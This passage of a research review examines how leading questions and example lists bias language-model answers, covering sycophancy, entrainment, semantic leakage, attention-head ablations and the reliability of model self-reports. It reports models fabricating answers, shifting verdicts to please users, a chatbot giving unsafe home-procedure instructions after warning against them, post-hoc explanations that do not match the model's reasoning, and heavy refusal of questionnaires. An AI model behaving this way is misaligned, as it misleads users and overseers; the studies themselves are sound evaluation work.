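A score of 0 means the push makes no difference, and 0.3 means the model chooses the verdict about twice as often when pushed towards it. On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (about 3.3 times as often) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (about 1.3 times as often).

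Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, and commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, the score was 1.83 for a command that expressed high certainty and 0.02 for a question that did the same. Bhalla and Gligorić tried a prompt that made models consider the opposite suggestion, which brought most scores close to zero.

The largest scores are easy to misread. One wording gave Mistral Large 3 a score of 5.97, which looks like a ratio of almost a million. But the full formula adds a millionth to both rates to avoid dividing by zero, so a model would get this score if it chose the verdict 93% of the time when pushed towards it and never when pushed away. A few such scores can dominate an average, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

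Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. On debate questions, its average score was −0.35 when the user sounded certain, meaning it chose a position less than half as often when pushed towards it as when pushed away from it. When the user pushed by asking a question, the score fell to −0.97, or about one-ninth as often.

These studies seem to disagree about the effect of uncertainty. In Parikh's study, models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", whereas Seo and colleagues found that an unsure user had the least influence, and Bhalla and Gligorić found that certainty usually increased agreement. One possible reason is that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" is easy to accept because it can mean only that Luna might be better, while "I am not very sure that the answer is X" gives the model a reason to doubt X. That probably isn't the full explanation, since "maybe?" still produced about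 21 points more agreement than "right?" when the question was whether to go with Luna. So it is hard to predict whether "What caused the delays, maybe late deliveries?" would be safer than "such as late deliveries".

### Questions and routine work

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, many involving software packages that don't exist, and worded each request in one of ten ways. Models fabricated an answer 44% of the time after "Quick question, how do I...?" and 43% of the time when the user said they were learning a programming language. The rate was 52% when the user mentioned a deadline, 56% when they mentioned an instruction from a manager, and 64% when they wanted an example "for our internal docs".

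The documentation phrasing was 21 points above the two lowest phrasings, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. But Dasu and colleagues tested each request in only one phrasing, so the content varied along with the wording. The 23 requests for internal documentation may have been harder to recognise as impossible than the 30 quick questions. The order of the phrasings stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since requests of the same type also differ.

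What users asked for mattered more than how they phrased it. Models fabricated an answer 94% of the time when asked to use a nonexistent JavaScript package with a plausible name, but only 14% of the time when the name was a misspelling of a real package. In an example list, the plausibility of an item like "late deliveries" may likewise matter more than whether "such as" or "for instance" comes before it. This is an inference, because the models were asked to write code, not to answer questions about a document.

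### How often people ask leading questions

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied how people phrase health questions to chatbots. They collected about 11,000 real conversations and used a model to identify leading questions about treatment. "Will this drug work for my condition?" would count as leading, while "What would be the best drug for my condition?" would not. About 23% of messages that asked about treatment were leading, and about a third of the conversations that asked about treatment included at least one leading question. When people checked 100 messages, they found that the model had classified 88% correctly.

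Many leading questions are harmless, because the treatment the user names may be a good one. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, and both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18 cases, or 24%. Combining the two percentages suggests that roughly one treatment message in twenty names an inappropriate treatment. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home. The chatbot said that only a professional should do it, then gave instructions anyway.

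The researchers found that people often suggest an answer when they ask about treatment, but people asking about project records may do so more or less often. The researchers studied the users' messages and did not measure how often leading questions produced worse answers. They also didn't count example lists, though a question that names one drug resembles a list with a single example.

### Three ways to ask about late deliveries

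In the project record, staff illness is the only cause of the delays, and nothing mentions deliveries. The table applies the findings to the three versions of the question. The errors in the last column are inferences, because none of the studies tested these questions.

| Question | What the user says about late deliveries | Errors to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries?" | They are one possible answer | Late deliveries as a repeated example, or a similar invented cause |
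| "What caused the delays? For instance, were there late deliveries?" | They may or may not have happened | A correct "no" that leaves out staff illness |
| "I know late deliveries were one cause; what were the others?" | They happened and caused delay | Accepting late deliveries, and inventing more causes to go with them |

The third version seems the most likely to lead a model to give the user a false cause. It asserts what the first version only suggests, and in the multiple-choice tests an assertion usually shifted models' answers more than a mention did. It also resembles the requests that described a false claim as widely accepted. The plural "others" implies at least two more causes, but the record contains only one.

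It is less clear whether the second version is safer than the first. It allows the model to answer no, and in Jung and Gonen's tests, models invented less when asked whether a made-up thing existed than when asked what it meant. In the commitment study, questions also influenced some models less than commands did. But the second version still mentions late deliveries, and asking about them last could draw the model's attention away from the more general question. This wording might produce fewer invented causes but more omissions.

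The third version can also lead to a misleading answer even when the model invents nothing. If the model replies "The other cause was staff illness", the only cause it names is in the record, but "other" implies that the user's false claim about deliveries is true. A researcher who checked only the causes named in the answer would mark it as correct. To catch this error, they would also have to note whether the model told the user that the record doesn't mention late deliveries.

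## Why do words in the prompt pull the answer towards them?

All three of these questions put the words "late deliveries" into the model's input. Experiments suggest that this alone makes a model more likely to write about deliveries, whatever the user says about them. The experiments used random words, short factual statements and pictures, not example lists, so applying their results to example lists is an inference.

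### From scores to probabilities

For each possible next token, a language model calculates a score called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a word = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all the words

Here e is about 2.718. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a model has read the project record and has to complete "Cause of the delays:" with one of three words, though a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Without an example list, the logits are 2.0 for "illness", 1.0 for "deliveries" and 0.5 for "none". Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the probability of "illness" is 7.39/11.76, or 63%. Now suppose giving late deliveries as an example adds 1.5 to the logit of "deliveries" and changes nothing else.

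| Next word | Logit without the list | Probability without the list | Logit with the list | Probability with the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| illness | 2.0 | 63% | 2.0 | 35% |
| deliveries | 1.0 | 23% | 2.5 | 57% |
| none | 0.5 | 14% | 0.5 | 8% |

"Deliveries" is now the most likely word. The logit of "illness" hasn't changed, but its probability has almost halved because the probabilities of the three words must add up to 100%. Boosting a false answer can therefore make the model less likely to give a true one or to abstain.

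As in the multiple-choice tests by Yao and colleagues, the same boost matters much less when the right answer has a much higher logit than the others. If "illness" had a logit of 5.0, the list would lower its probability only from 97% to 91%.

Earlier words affect the logits through attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and brings in information mainly from those with the largest weights. One head might carry information from "deliveries" in the question to the point where the model produces the next word. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, has 1,024 heads. Researchers can switch a head off by setting its output to zero, then see how the logits change.

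### Even random words become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a word a higher probability merely because it has already appeared in the prompt. They called this contextual entrainment.

Researchers gave five models factual prompts to complete, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". They added a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word ("Promotion") before each prompt. In every model, the word from the added text, such as "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion", became more likely as the next word. Its probability typically started between 0.001% and 0.1% and could increase by a factor of 10 to 100.

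Added text sometimes helped. Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before the same prompt, the model's top answers included "Spanish". An example list can clarify a question in the same way.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a program to choose which heads to switch off to widen the gap between the logits of the correct word and the distracting one. A penalty kept the number of heads small. For questions about capital cities, the program selected 36 heads.

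The researchers tested these heads on facts that the program had not used. Normally, mentioning another capital moved that capital from about 1,757th to 38th place, on average, among all possible next tokens. With the 36 heads off, it moved only from 1,707th to 1,290th. The model's scores on arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. Because the program had searched for heads with this effect, the effect itself is less interesting than the fact that so few heads were enough and that turning them off also worked on new facts.

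In this test, entrainment changed the probabilities, but the correct capital remained the model's top answer throughout. Even after the distracting text, its logit was 7.7 higher on average, making its probability about 2,200 times as high.

A question about delays may be more vulnerable because late deliveries are already a plausible cause. But the user has pasted in the record, so "staff illness" is also in the prompt and should get a boost too. The two boosts could partly cancel out. Entrainment might do the most harm when the record gives no cause, because "late deliveries" would get a boost while "not stated" would not.

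### How strong is the pull?

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the added text raised the logit of the distracting word in models of different sizes. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models in Cerebras-GPT, an older family that had only been pretrained.

| Text before the question | Rise with 111 million parameters | Rise with 13 billion parameters |
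| --- | --- | --- |
| A random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| A true statement on a related subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| A false answer to the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |

The larger model resisted false answers better but copied random words more, so the boost of 1.5 in the invented example is realistic for a random word. An example list is probably more like a related statement, because it is about the right subject but doesn't answer the question.

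Related statements also raised the logit of the correct answer. In the largest model it rose by 3.34, only about 0.55 less than the logit of the distracting word. A relative gain of that size would have left "illness" ahead of "deliveries" in the invented example.

In June 2026, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this work to whole sentences. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to give that sentence as its answer. For a sentence made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the measure is

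entrainment = (1/n) Σ ln P(tᵢ | sentence, question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − (1/n) Σ ln P(tᵢ | question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The measure is the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens when the sentence is in the prompt, minus the average when it is not. Across six models, the difference averaged 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. At that rate, a six-token sentence would become about 180,000 times as likely, though it might still be very unlikely. The measure also gives the model the beginning of the sentence before scoring the rest. A model that has just been given "Paris is part of" can easily copy "France", even if it would never have started its answer that way.

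Liu and Chu therefore checked what the six models actually answered. Without an added sentence, they were right 74.1% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 55.9% after a true sentence about something else and to 46.5% after a false one about the subject of the question. Versions trained to follow instructions did better. The true sentence lowered their accuracy by at most 6.6 percentage points, and one of the three improved slightly.

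Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads reduced the average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. Switching off heads chosen separately for each type of fact reduced it to 0.05. Niu and colleagues had concluded that such heads are largely specific to one type of fact, but Liu and Chu found some that worked across many types. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, also found reusable heads in tests of 19 kinds of relationship between words.

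In the test of these heads, adding a true but unhelpful sentence lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Removing entrainment restored only a small part of that loss. Accuracy rose to 64.5% when the shared heads were switched off, and to 62.1% when the heads chosen for each type of fact were switched off. The sentence may also do harm in other ways, or switching off the heads may remove something useful to the model. Even without an added sentence, switching off the heads chosen for each type of fact lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

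### From late deliveries to a customs hold

Contextual entrainment can help explain why a model repeats "late deliveries", but not why it adds a customs hold, which the user never mentioned. A possible explanation is semantic leakage, in which the meaning of a word in the prompt influences parts of the answer where it is irrelevant. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

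They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and compared the answers with those to matching prompts that left out the irrelevant idea. An answer scored 1 if it was closer in meaning to that idea than the comparison answer was, 0 if further away and 0.5 if equally close. The average score is the leak rate, which should be 50% if the idea has no influence. The 13 models had leak rates between 61% and 86%, depending partly on which of three automatic similarity measures the researchers used. When two people judged the answers of Llama 3 70B Instruct, its leak rate was 66.7%.

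That does not mean two-thirds of its answers leaked. If a share L of answers always score 1 and the rest average 0.5, then

L + (1 − L)/2 = 0.667

so L is about one-third.

Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than versions without that training. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training may favour specific answers over generic ones. An assistant could therefore be fairly good at ignoring an irrelevant sentence, as in Liu and Chu's test, and still produce ideas related to it.

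In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (October 2026) tested whether models are only guessing what someone who likes koalas would be like. They used prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the prompt was about one person.

They found a similar effect when they asked models to guess a stranger's gender. When the stranger was simply walking down the street, 14.2% of the answers were "female". When the stranger passed something stereotypically associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, the figure rose to 34.8%. An idea can therefore influence an answer even when it isn't a fact about the subject. Late deliveries might have this effect when a user mentions them only as an example.

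Leakage also seems to depend on how much freedom the model has. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. None of the stories contained the secret word, but when Opus was given a word and two stories, it picked the matching story 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

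Short jokes showed no such leakage, partly because models often told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Five-paragraph essays showed little in most models. Leakage may also be unlikely in a brief answer based on a clear project record, but a model has more room to invent related details in a long account of why a project ran late.

The word still influenced the models' stories when Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with it. Opus then matched the word to the right story only 25% of the time, because its stories were noticeably unlike what the word would suggest. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also reports that models told to avoid a concept mostly left out the word, but wrote text closer to the concept than when the prompt didn't mention the concept. A list may therefore influence an answer that repeats none of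 its items.

Some attention heads can carry meaning without exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues switched off 32 heads that copy exact tokens in Llama 2 7B. The model then began to paraphrase when the prompt called for a word-for-word copy. When they switched off heads that copy meanings, the model got worse at translation and synonyms, but not at exact copying. Heads that copy meanings might turn "late deliveries" into "shipments behind schedule". A customs hold is a different event, so the model would need a further association to reach it.

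### Extra flowers in a picture

A model may also invent items to fit a description in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) tested three models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers first asked how many objects of a certain kind a picture showed and kept the pictures for which the model answered correctly. They then overstated the number, for example by asking the model to describe four waterlilies when there were three.

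When the picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, acceptance rose to 80% or 90%. Models complied with a request to describe 59 cats when there were nine. Some also described the nonexistent objects in detail.

The models were less confident in their own counts when there were more objects. Two of the models accepted the false number more often when they were less confident in the correct count, but this link was weak in the third. As in the invented example with "illness" and "deliveries", a suggestion seems to have more effect when the right answer is less strongly favoured over the alternatives.

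The researchers then switched off between three and ten heads in each model. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave the false number and the percentage that gave the true one. Some answers gave no number.

| Model | Heads switched off | False number, before | False number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
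| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Switching off these heads cut how often the models accepted the false number by at least 40 percentage points in every model, while accuracy on ordinary counting questions changed little or improved. It also made the models less likely to accept a false colour, as when they were asked to describe a purple banana and the banana was yellow. The heads therefore seem to carry other details from the prompt into the answer as well as numbers.

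Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, found heads with a similar effect in Llama 2, a text-only model. Their questions contained false details, such as the wrong year for Einstein's Nobel Prize. The 13-billion-parameter version answered only 24.3% of one set correctly, although it could recall the relevant facts when asked directly. Limiting the influence of about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%.

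These prompts contained false presuppositions, but a list of examples doesn't have to. The phrase "such as late deliveries" leaves open how many causes to find, unlike "the four waterlilies", which specifies how many flowers to describe. A question more like these prompts is "I know late deliveries were one cause; what were the others?" A model might invent causes to match the plural "others", as the image models invented flowers.

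*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that numbers in a prompt drew language models' estimates towards them, and that longer reasoning did not weaken this effect. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced the effect slightly, but the test had only five questions and the result just missed statistical significance.

### Wrong answers to familiar questions

A change to the prompt sometimes causes an error even when it doesn't suggest an answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models general knowledge questions six times each and kept the questions that a model always answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with different opening text. Some openings told the model to be truthful, while others sounded like a hesitant user or contained typing errors.

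The models now got between 4% and 14% of the answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said Arctic fox when the prompt opened with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The opening text may not have caused all of these errors, because the researchers also cut the number of demonstrations from three to one.

To test whether the models still had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of these errors, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions that a model had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the models often still had the knowledge, although the adjustment left most of the errors uncorrected.

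In Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of scientists, about 61% of Claude's errors at a low reasoning setting were on questions where it knew both of the relevant facts.

A model might find "staff illness" in the record when asked a plain question but miss it when the question is longer, whatever the extra words are. A test of example lists could check for this by replacing the list with a harmless addition of similar length, such as "What caused the delays, in the period that this project record covers?" If this version produced as many errors as the list, the listed items would not be the reason.

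### Which errors could each mechanism explain?

The table applies these findings to the three kinds of error. Its links between findings and errors are all inferences, since none of the experiments used a list of possible answers introduced by "such as".

| Finding | Repeated example | Added invention | Omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual entrainment, for words or sentences | Likely, because the listed words are in the prompt | Not by itself | Possible, if the listed words displace a true answer |
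| Semantic leakage | Possible, perhaps in different words | Likely, because related ideas can enter the answer | Possible, if related ideas displace a true answer |
| Prompt-induced errors in counting | Possible, if the same heads carry listed items into the answer | Possible, especially if the question implies a number of causes | Possible, if the prompt outweighs the record |
| Errors despite knowledge | Possible, but nothing makes a listed item the likely error | Possible, but nothing makes a similar item the likely error | Possible, if the model fails to use what it found |

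Omissions are harder to predict than the probabilities in the invented example suggest. In that example, the model had to choose one word, so choosing "deliveries" meant leaving out "illness". In an ordinary answer, it can write "late deliveries and staff illness", which repeats a listed example but omits nothing. The model leaves out staff illness only if it ends its answer before mentioning it.

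These mechanisms could also combine with rewards for guessing and a tendency to accept the user's assumptions. To separate these effects, a researcher could put the same words somewhere irrelevant in the prompt, such as "Please report late deliveries to the front desk. What caused the delays to this project?" If the model blamed late deliveries as often as it did after "such as late deliveries", the presence of the words alone would be enough to explain the error. If it blamed them less often, offering them as possible answers would have an effect of its own.

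## What happens when the examples concern the model itself?

A user who doubts that deliveries were late can check the project record, but there is usually no such record of a chatbot's habits or feelings. Suppose a user asks, "Do you have odd habits, such as avoiding certain words, or moments of frustration?" and the model replies that it avoids the word "very", gets frustrated by vague instructions and tends to apologise twice. The first two items follow the user's examples and the third is new, but all three sound plausible.

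A model has little evidence about its own habits. It ordinarily has no record of its other conversations, so it can't count how often it has avoided a word. It can use the current conversation, which may have only just begun, and descriptions of chatbots in its training text, which may be about older models. It may also have some access to its own activations, though researchers disagree about how much.

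None of the studies described here varied an example list in a question about the model itself. They varied the interviewer's attitude, the opening of the prompt, the format of the answer or the model's activations, so applying their results to lists is an inference. They also don't settle whether models have feelings. A model might have something like frustration and still mention it only because the user did, or deny it only because its developer trained it to.

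### What could anyone check?

Some habits show up in a large collection of answers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers with "This is a question I" when researchers asked about its circumstances. A user who saw one such answer would not recognise a habit, and a model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier answers to compare it with.

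The system card also describes a fault that resembles avoiding a word. In roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to write one word or number and produced another. If a model's output in a new conversation included a claim to have this fault, the claim might be correct by luck, or because the model's training text described the fault in an older model.

Researchers can look for frustration using probes, which measure how far a model's activations point in a direction associated with a concept. In one test, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get a result from a tool that returned nothing. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, while the reading for "desperate" rose gradually. Anthropic does not take these readings as evidence for or against experience. The probes also respond to the emotions of any character in the text, so the word "frustration" in a user's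 list might raise the reading by itself.

Other claims are harder to check. Robert Long, the founder of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that Claude was very prone to describing loneliness between conversations. Long doubted these descriptions because a model doesn't know when a conversation begins or how long ago the last one ended. He thought Claude might have learned the idea from its training text and be genuinely upset by it, or might only be predicting what an AI would say.

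| Claim | What could support it | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I avoid certain words" | Word counts over many answers | Anyone with enough answers |
| "I was frustrated earlier in this conversation" | Probe readings from before the question | Someone with access to the activations |
| "I get frustrated in other conversations" | Transcripts and probe readings from those conversations | Usually only the developer |
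| "I am lonely between conversations" | Unclear, since there is no conversation to examine | Probably nobody |

### Interviewers who lean one way

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to interview models about 17 aspects of their situation, such as their lack of long-term memory. After each interview, the model rated its feelings about that aspect on a seven-point scale. To measure suggestibility, the researchers told some interviewers to lead the model towards a positive view and others towards a negative one, then compared the average ratings.

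The gap was smaller for later models, particularly compared with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Mythos Preview was still "somewhat swayed", but it usually kept its main position and objected when the interviewer seemed too biased.

A model that always answered "neutral" would show no gap, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the answers are accurate. The comparison also can't detect an influence that both kinds of interview share. One of the opening questions was "How do you feel about your lack of long-horizon memory?", which assumes that the model has feelings about it. That assumption could lead the model to report a feeling whichever way the interviewer leaned.

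Eleos did its own assessment, using some automated tests and 259 manual interviews with two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. It found the model "significantly less suggestible" than Opus 4 on topics related to AI welfare. Its summary in the system card doesn't explain how it judged suggestibility or give a score for either model, so "significantly" could refer to a statistical test or just to a difference that the interviewers found striking. Both assessments found a difference in the same direction, which makes it more credible that newer Claude models resist this kind of pressure better, but neither shows how those models respond to a friendly question that offers examples after "such as".

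Framing can have a large effect on a model's answers even without a leading interviewer. Anthropic asked models to choose between a change to their own situation, such as more say in their training, and saving a user several hours of work. Opus 4.6 chose the change 47% of the time when the question was plain, and 80% when it began with "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". A note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare raised the figure to 90%. Mythos Preview chose the change 59% of the time with the plain question, and the system card gives both 83% and 91% for the welfare-team version.

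Yet when only the wording and the order of the options changed, Mythos Preview departed from its own most common answer just 8% of the time over 30 versions of each question. An example list is more like the welfare-team introduction than like a rewording, because it adds something new. A changed answer isn't always a mistake, since the note about training gives a model a reason to reconsider. But "such as moments of frustration" contains no information about whether the model has been frustrated.

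The framing of a question may affect more than the words of the answer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos* that probes showed more joy and less sadness in Claude Mythos 5 when a question opened with an introduction from the welfare team.

*Claude and Performative Uncertainty* describes the experiment that produced the largest change, which tested two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the control conditions, the models reported having an experience 0% to 2% of the time. After a prompt about the model's own processing, they did so 100% of the time, although the final question was the same. At least one set of answers must be wrong about the models, unless the prompt changed whether they had an experience.

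### Models that warn about their own answers

Recent Claude models often say that nobody should rely on their self-reports. Mythos Preview raised this concern in 83% of its interviews, on the grounds that the reports came from its training. When interviewers asked why that mattered, 96% of its explanations included Anthropic's interest in shaping the answers, and 57% included the possibility that training had taught it specific answers regardless of its true inner state.

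Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* gives figures for a later model. The claim that its reports were unreliable because it could not introspect appeared in Opus 5's answers 97% of the time, and the claim that it might be answering positively only because of its training appeared 74% of the time. Its estimate of the chance that its interests matter morally was 41%, but fell to between 15% and 35% when it had access to internal documents and a draft of its own system card. The documents may have contained better evidence or, as Mowshowitz suspects, a number for the model to copy.

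These warnings are self-reports too. Anthropic estimated which training texts contributed most to Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty, and often found texts about uncertainty over consciousness and experience. The warnings may still be correct, since a developer can train a model to say something true. But Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that another Claude model answered welfare questions as if it had learned how to answer them, and a model could learn to give warnings in the same way.

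A general warning also doesn't help the user tell which items in an answer to trust. The answer "I sometimes avoid certain words, though I can't verify this" still presents the user's example as a habit. A useful warning would have to show which items were based on evidence in the conversation and which came only from the user's question.

### The same statements in a different format

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave four models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire adapted from one for people. It covers subjects such as autonomy and purpose in life, and the models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Three were Claude models and the fourth was a version of Llama 3.1.

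The researchers left the statements unchanged but altered what surrounded them. In some versions, the model had to answer in a block of code, end its sentences with mathematical symbols or put a flower emoji after every word. In others, it first read a conversation between two unhappy people, or had an instruction to dislike cats. With the plain version, that made six conditions. Each model completed the questionnaire 21 times per condition, for a total of

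4 models × 6 conditions × 21 runs × 42 statements = 21,168 answers

The ratings were generally inconsistent across the conditions, although they did not vary at random. A dislike of cats should not affect a model's sense of purpose, so the inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the ratings measured something stable. The formatting might also have disrupted any task. If the same models became worse at rating the difficulty of arithmetic problems when they had to add flowers, the inconsistency would not be specific to self-reports. Tagliabue and Dung did not report such a comparison.

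They also found that most of the other models they tried refused these questions, some of them 80% to 100% of the time. They attribute the refusals to training and argue that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be suffering. An answer such as "I have no moments of frustration" may therefore look like a sensible refusal to invent examples without being evidence that the model has none.

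### Ratings compared with activations

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared what models reported with an internal measure taken before and after the question. They generated 100 conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every reply, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and asked separately how interested, focused and impulsive it was. None of these questions stayed in the conversation.

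They built each probe much as Itai and colleagues built their abstention direction. For happiness, they compared a model's activations while it acted happy with those while it acted sad. The probe score is

score = activations · direction

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction also changed its replies as expected, which suggests that the probes measured something relevant.

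The ratings barely followed the score from before the question, as they should have if they described the state the model was in then. They rose significantly with that score in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and even in those 13 it explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. They rose significantly with the score from after the question in 19 combinations, where it explained an average of 13.6%.

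Asking the question moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so mentioning a feeling was not the cause. All of these questions had to be answered with only a number, which may have caused the shift.

The ratings were not specific either. The rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant".

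A question about frustration could similarly help cause the state that the model reports. A researcher who used a probe to measure frustration only after the question might find that the reading matched the report, and wrongly conclude that the user's example had prompted an accurate memory. To check the memory, the researcher would need a probe reading from before the list appeared.

The result may not hold for the strongest models. Martorell and Bianchi used compressed versions of fairly small models, did not let them reason first, and used only one wording per state. The later probe reading also comes from the same calculation that produces the rating, so it may partly measure the rating the model is about to give.

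### Explanations after an error

People also ask models to explain their own mistakes. In an October 2026 study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led to its choices.

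DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. When the prompt gave no background about the answers, it was also the least accurate and most confident model. Only 23% of its matches were correct, compared with 33% for guessing, while its confidence was 88%. Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a description of how the model reached its judgement.

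The diagnosis may still have been right. DeepSeek V4 assigned the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, which is what stereotyping would produce. The comparison with GPT-4o is a better reason for doubt. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 34 of 42 sessions but mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of its 114 explanations. Since the two models made the mistake about equally often, the difference in how often they mentioned stereotypes probably lies largely in how they explain themselves. The study used only three texts, and Lee counted a word without checking whether each explanation applied it to the model's own reasoning.

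These models had the correct answer when they explained their errors, so they could work out a likely reason without any memory of their original reasoning. A user who asks, "Why did you get that wrong, such as stereotyping or rushing?" makes this even easier by supplying the reasons.

### Tests with a known answer

Some self-reports do track what happens inside a model. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Felix Binder and colleagues, who found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The second model could also learn what chatbots typically do, so if the first still predicts itself better, it must be using something the second lacks.

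They also cite Jack Lindsey's finding that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. Related work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in the activations even when the model answered that it had noticed nothing. A model can therefore fail to report something it has detected, as well as report something that isn't there.

Martorell and Bianchi also found some evidence of access. When they pushed a model's activations along the direction for the state in question, its rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. Averaged over the models, ratings under the two opposite pushes differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state.

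Researchers can also check a model's stated preferences against its behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung asked Claude models what they would like to discuss, then let them explore four virtual rooms of letters on different themes. On average, 42% of the letters that Opus 4 chose to read came from the room that matched its stated interests, compared with 25% if it had read equally from each. Eleos found a weaker link between stated preferences and choices in Mythos Preview, which said that it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

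The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports that independent measures of AI wellbeing agree more closely as models become more capable. Martorell and Bianchi did not find that ratings became more specific in more capable models, but their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The closer agreement could come from better access to internal states or from training that gives a model a more consistent character.

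In the tests by Binder and Lindsey, the researchers could compare the model's report with either its actual behaviour or the concept they had added. If the question doesn't name that concept, the model can't have taken a correct answer from the question. By contrast, a user who asks "Do you have moments of frustration?" supplies the answer in the question and doesn't know whether it is true.

Researchers could test example lists in the same way by training one copy of a model to avoid the word "however" and leaving another copy alone. They would count the word in both copies' writing to confirm the difference. Then they would ask each copy, in many new conversations, whether it has odd habits, with and without the phrase "such as avoiding certain words" in the question. The table shows two possible outcomes, using invented percentages of answers that include a claim to avoid words.

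| Question | Copy with the habit | Copy without the habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 20 | 2 |
| With examples, if the list only invites agreement | 70 | 52 |
| With examples, if the list mainly reminds | 70 | 5 |

In both outcomes, the list raises reports from the copy with the habit by 50 points. If reports from the other copy rise as much, the list has made the claim more common but no more informative. If the other copy's reports hardly change, the example has helped the model report something true that it would otherwise have left out, as examples sometimes do for people answering surveys.

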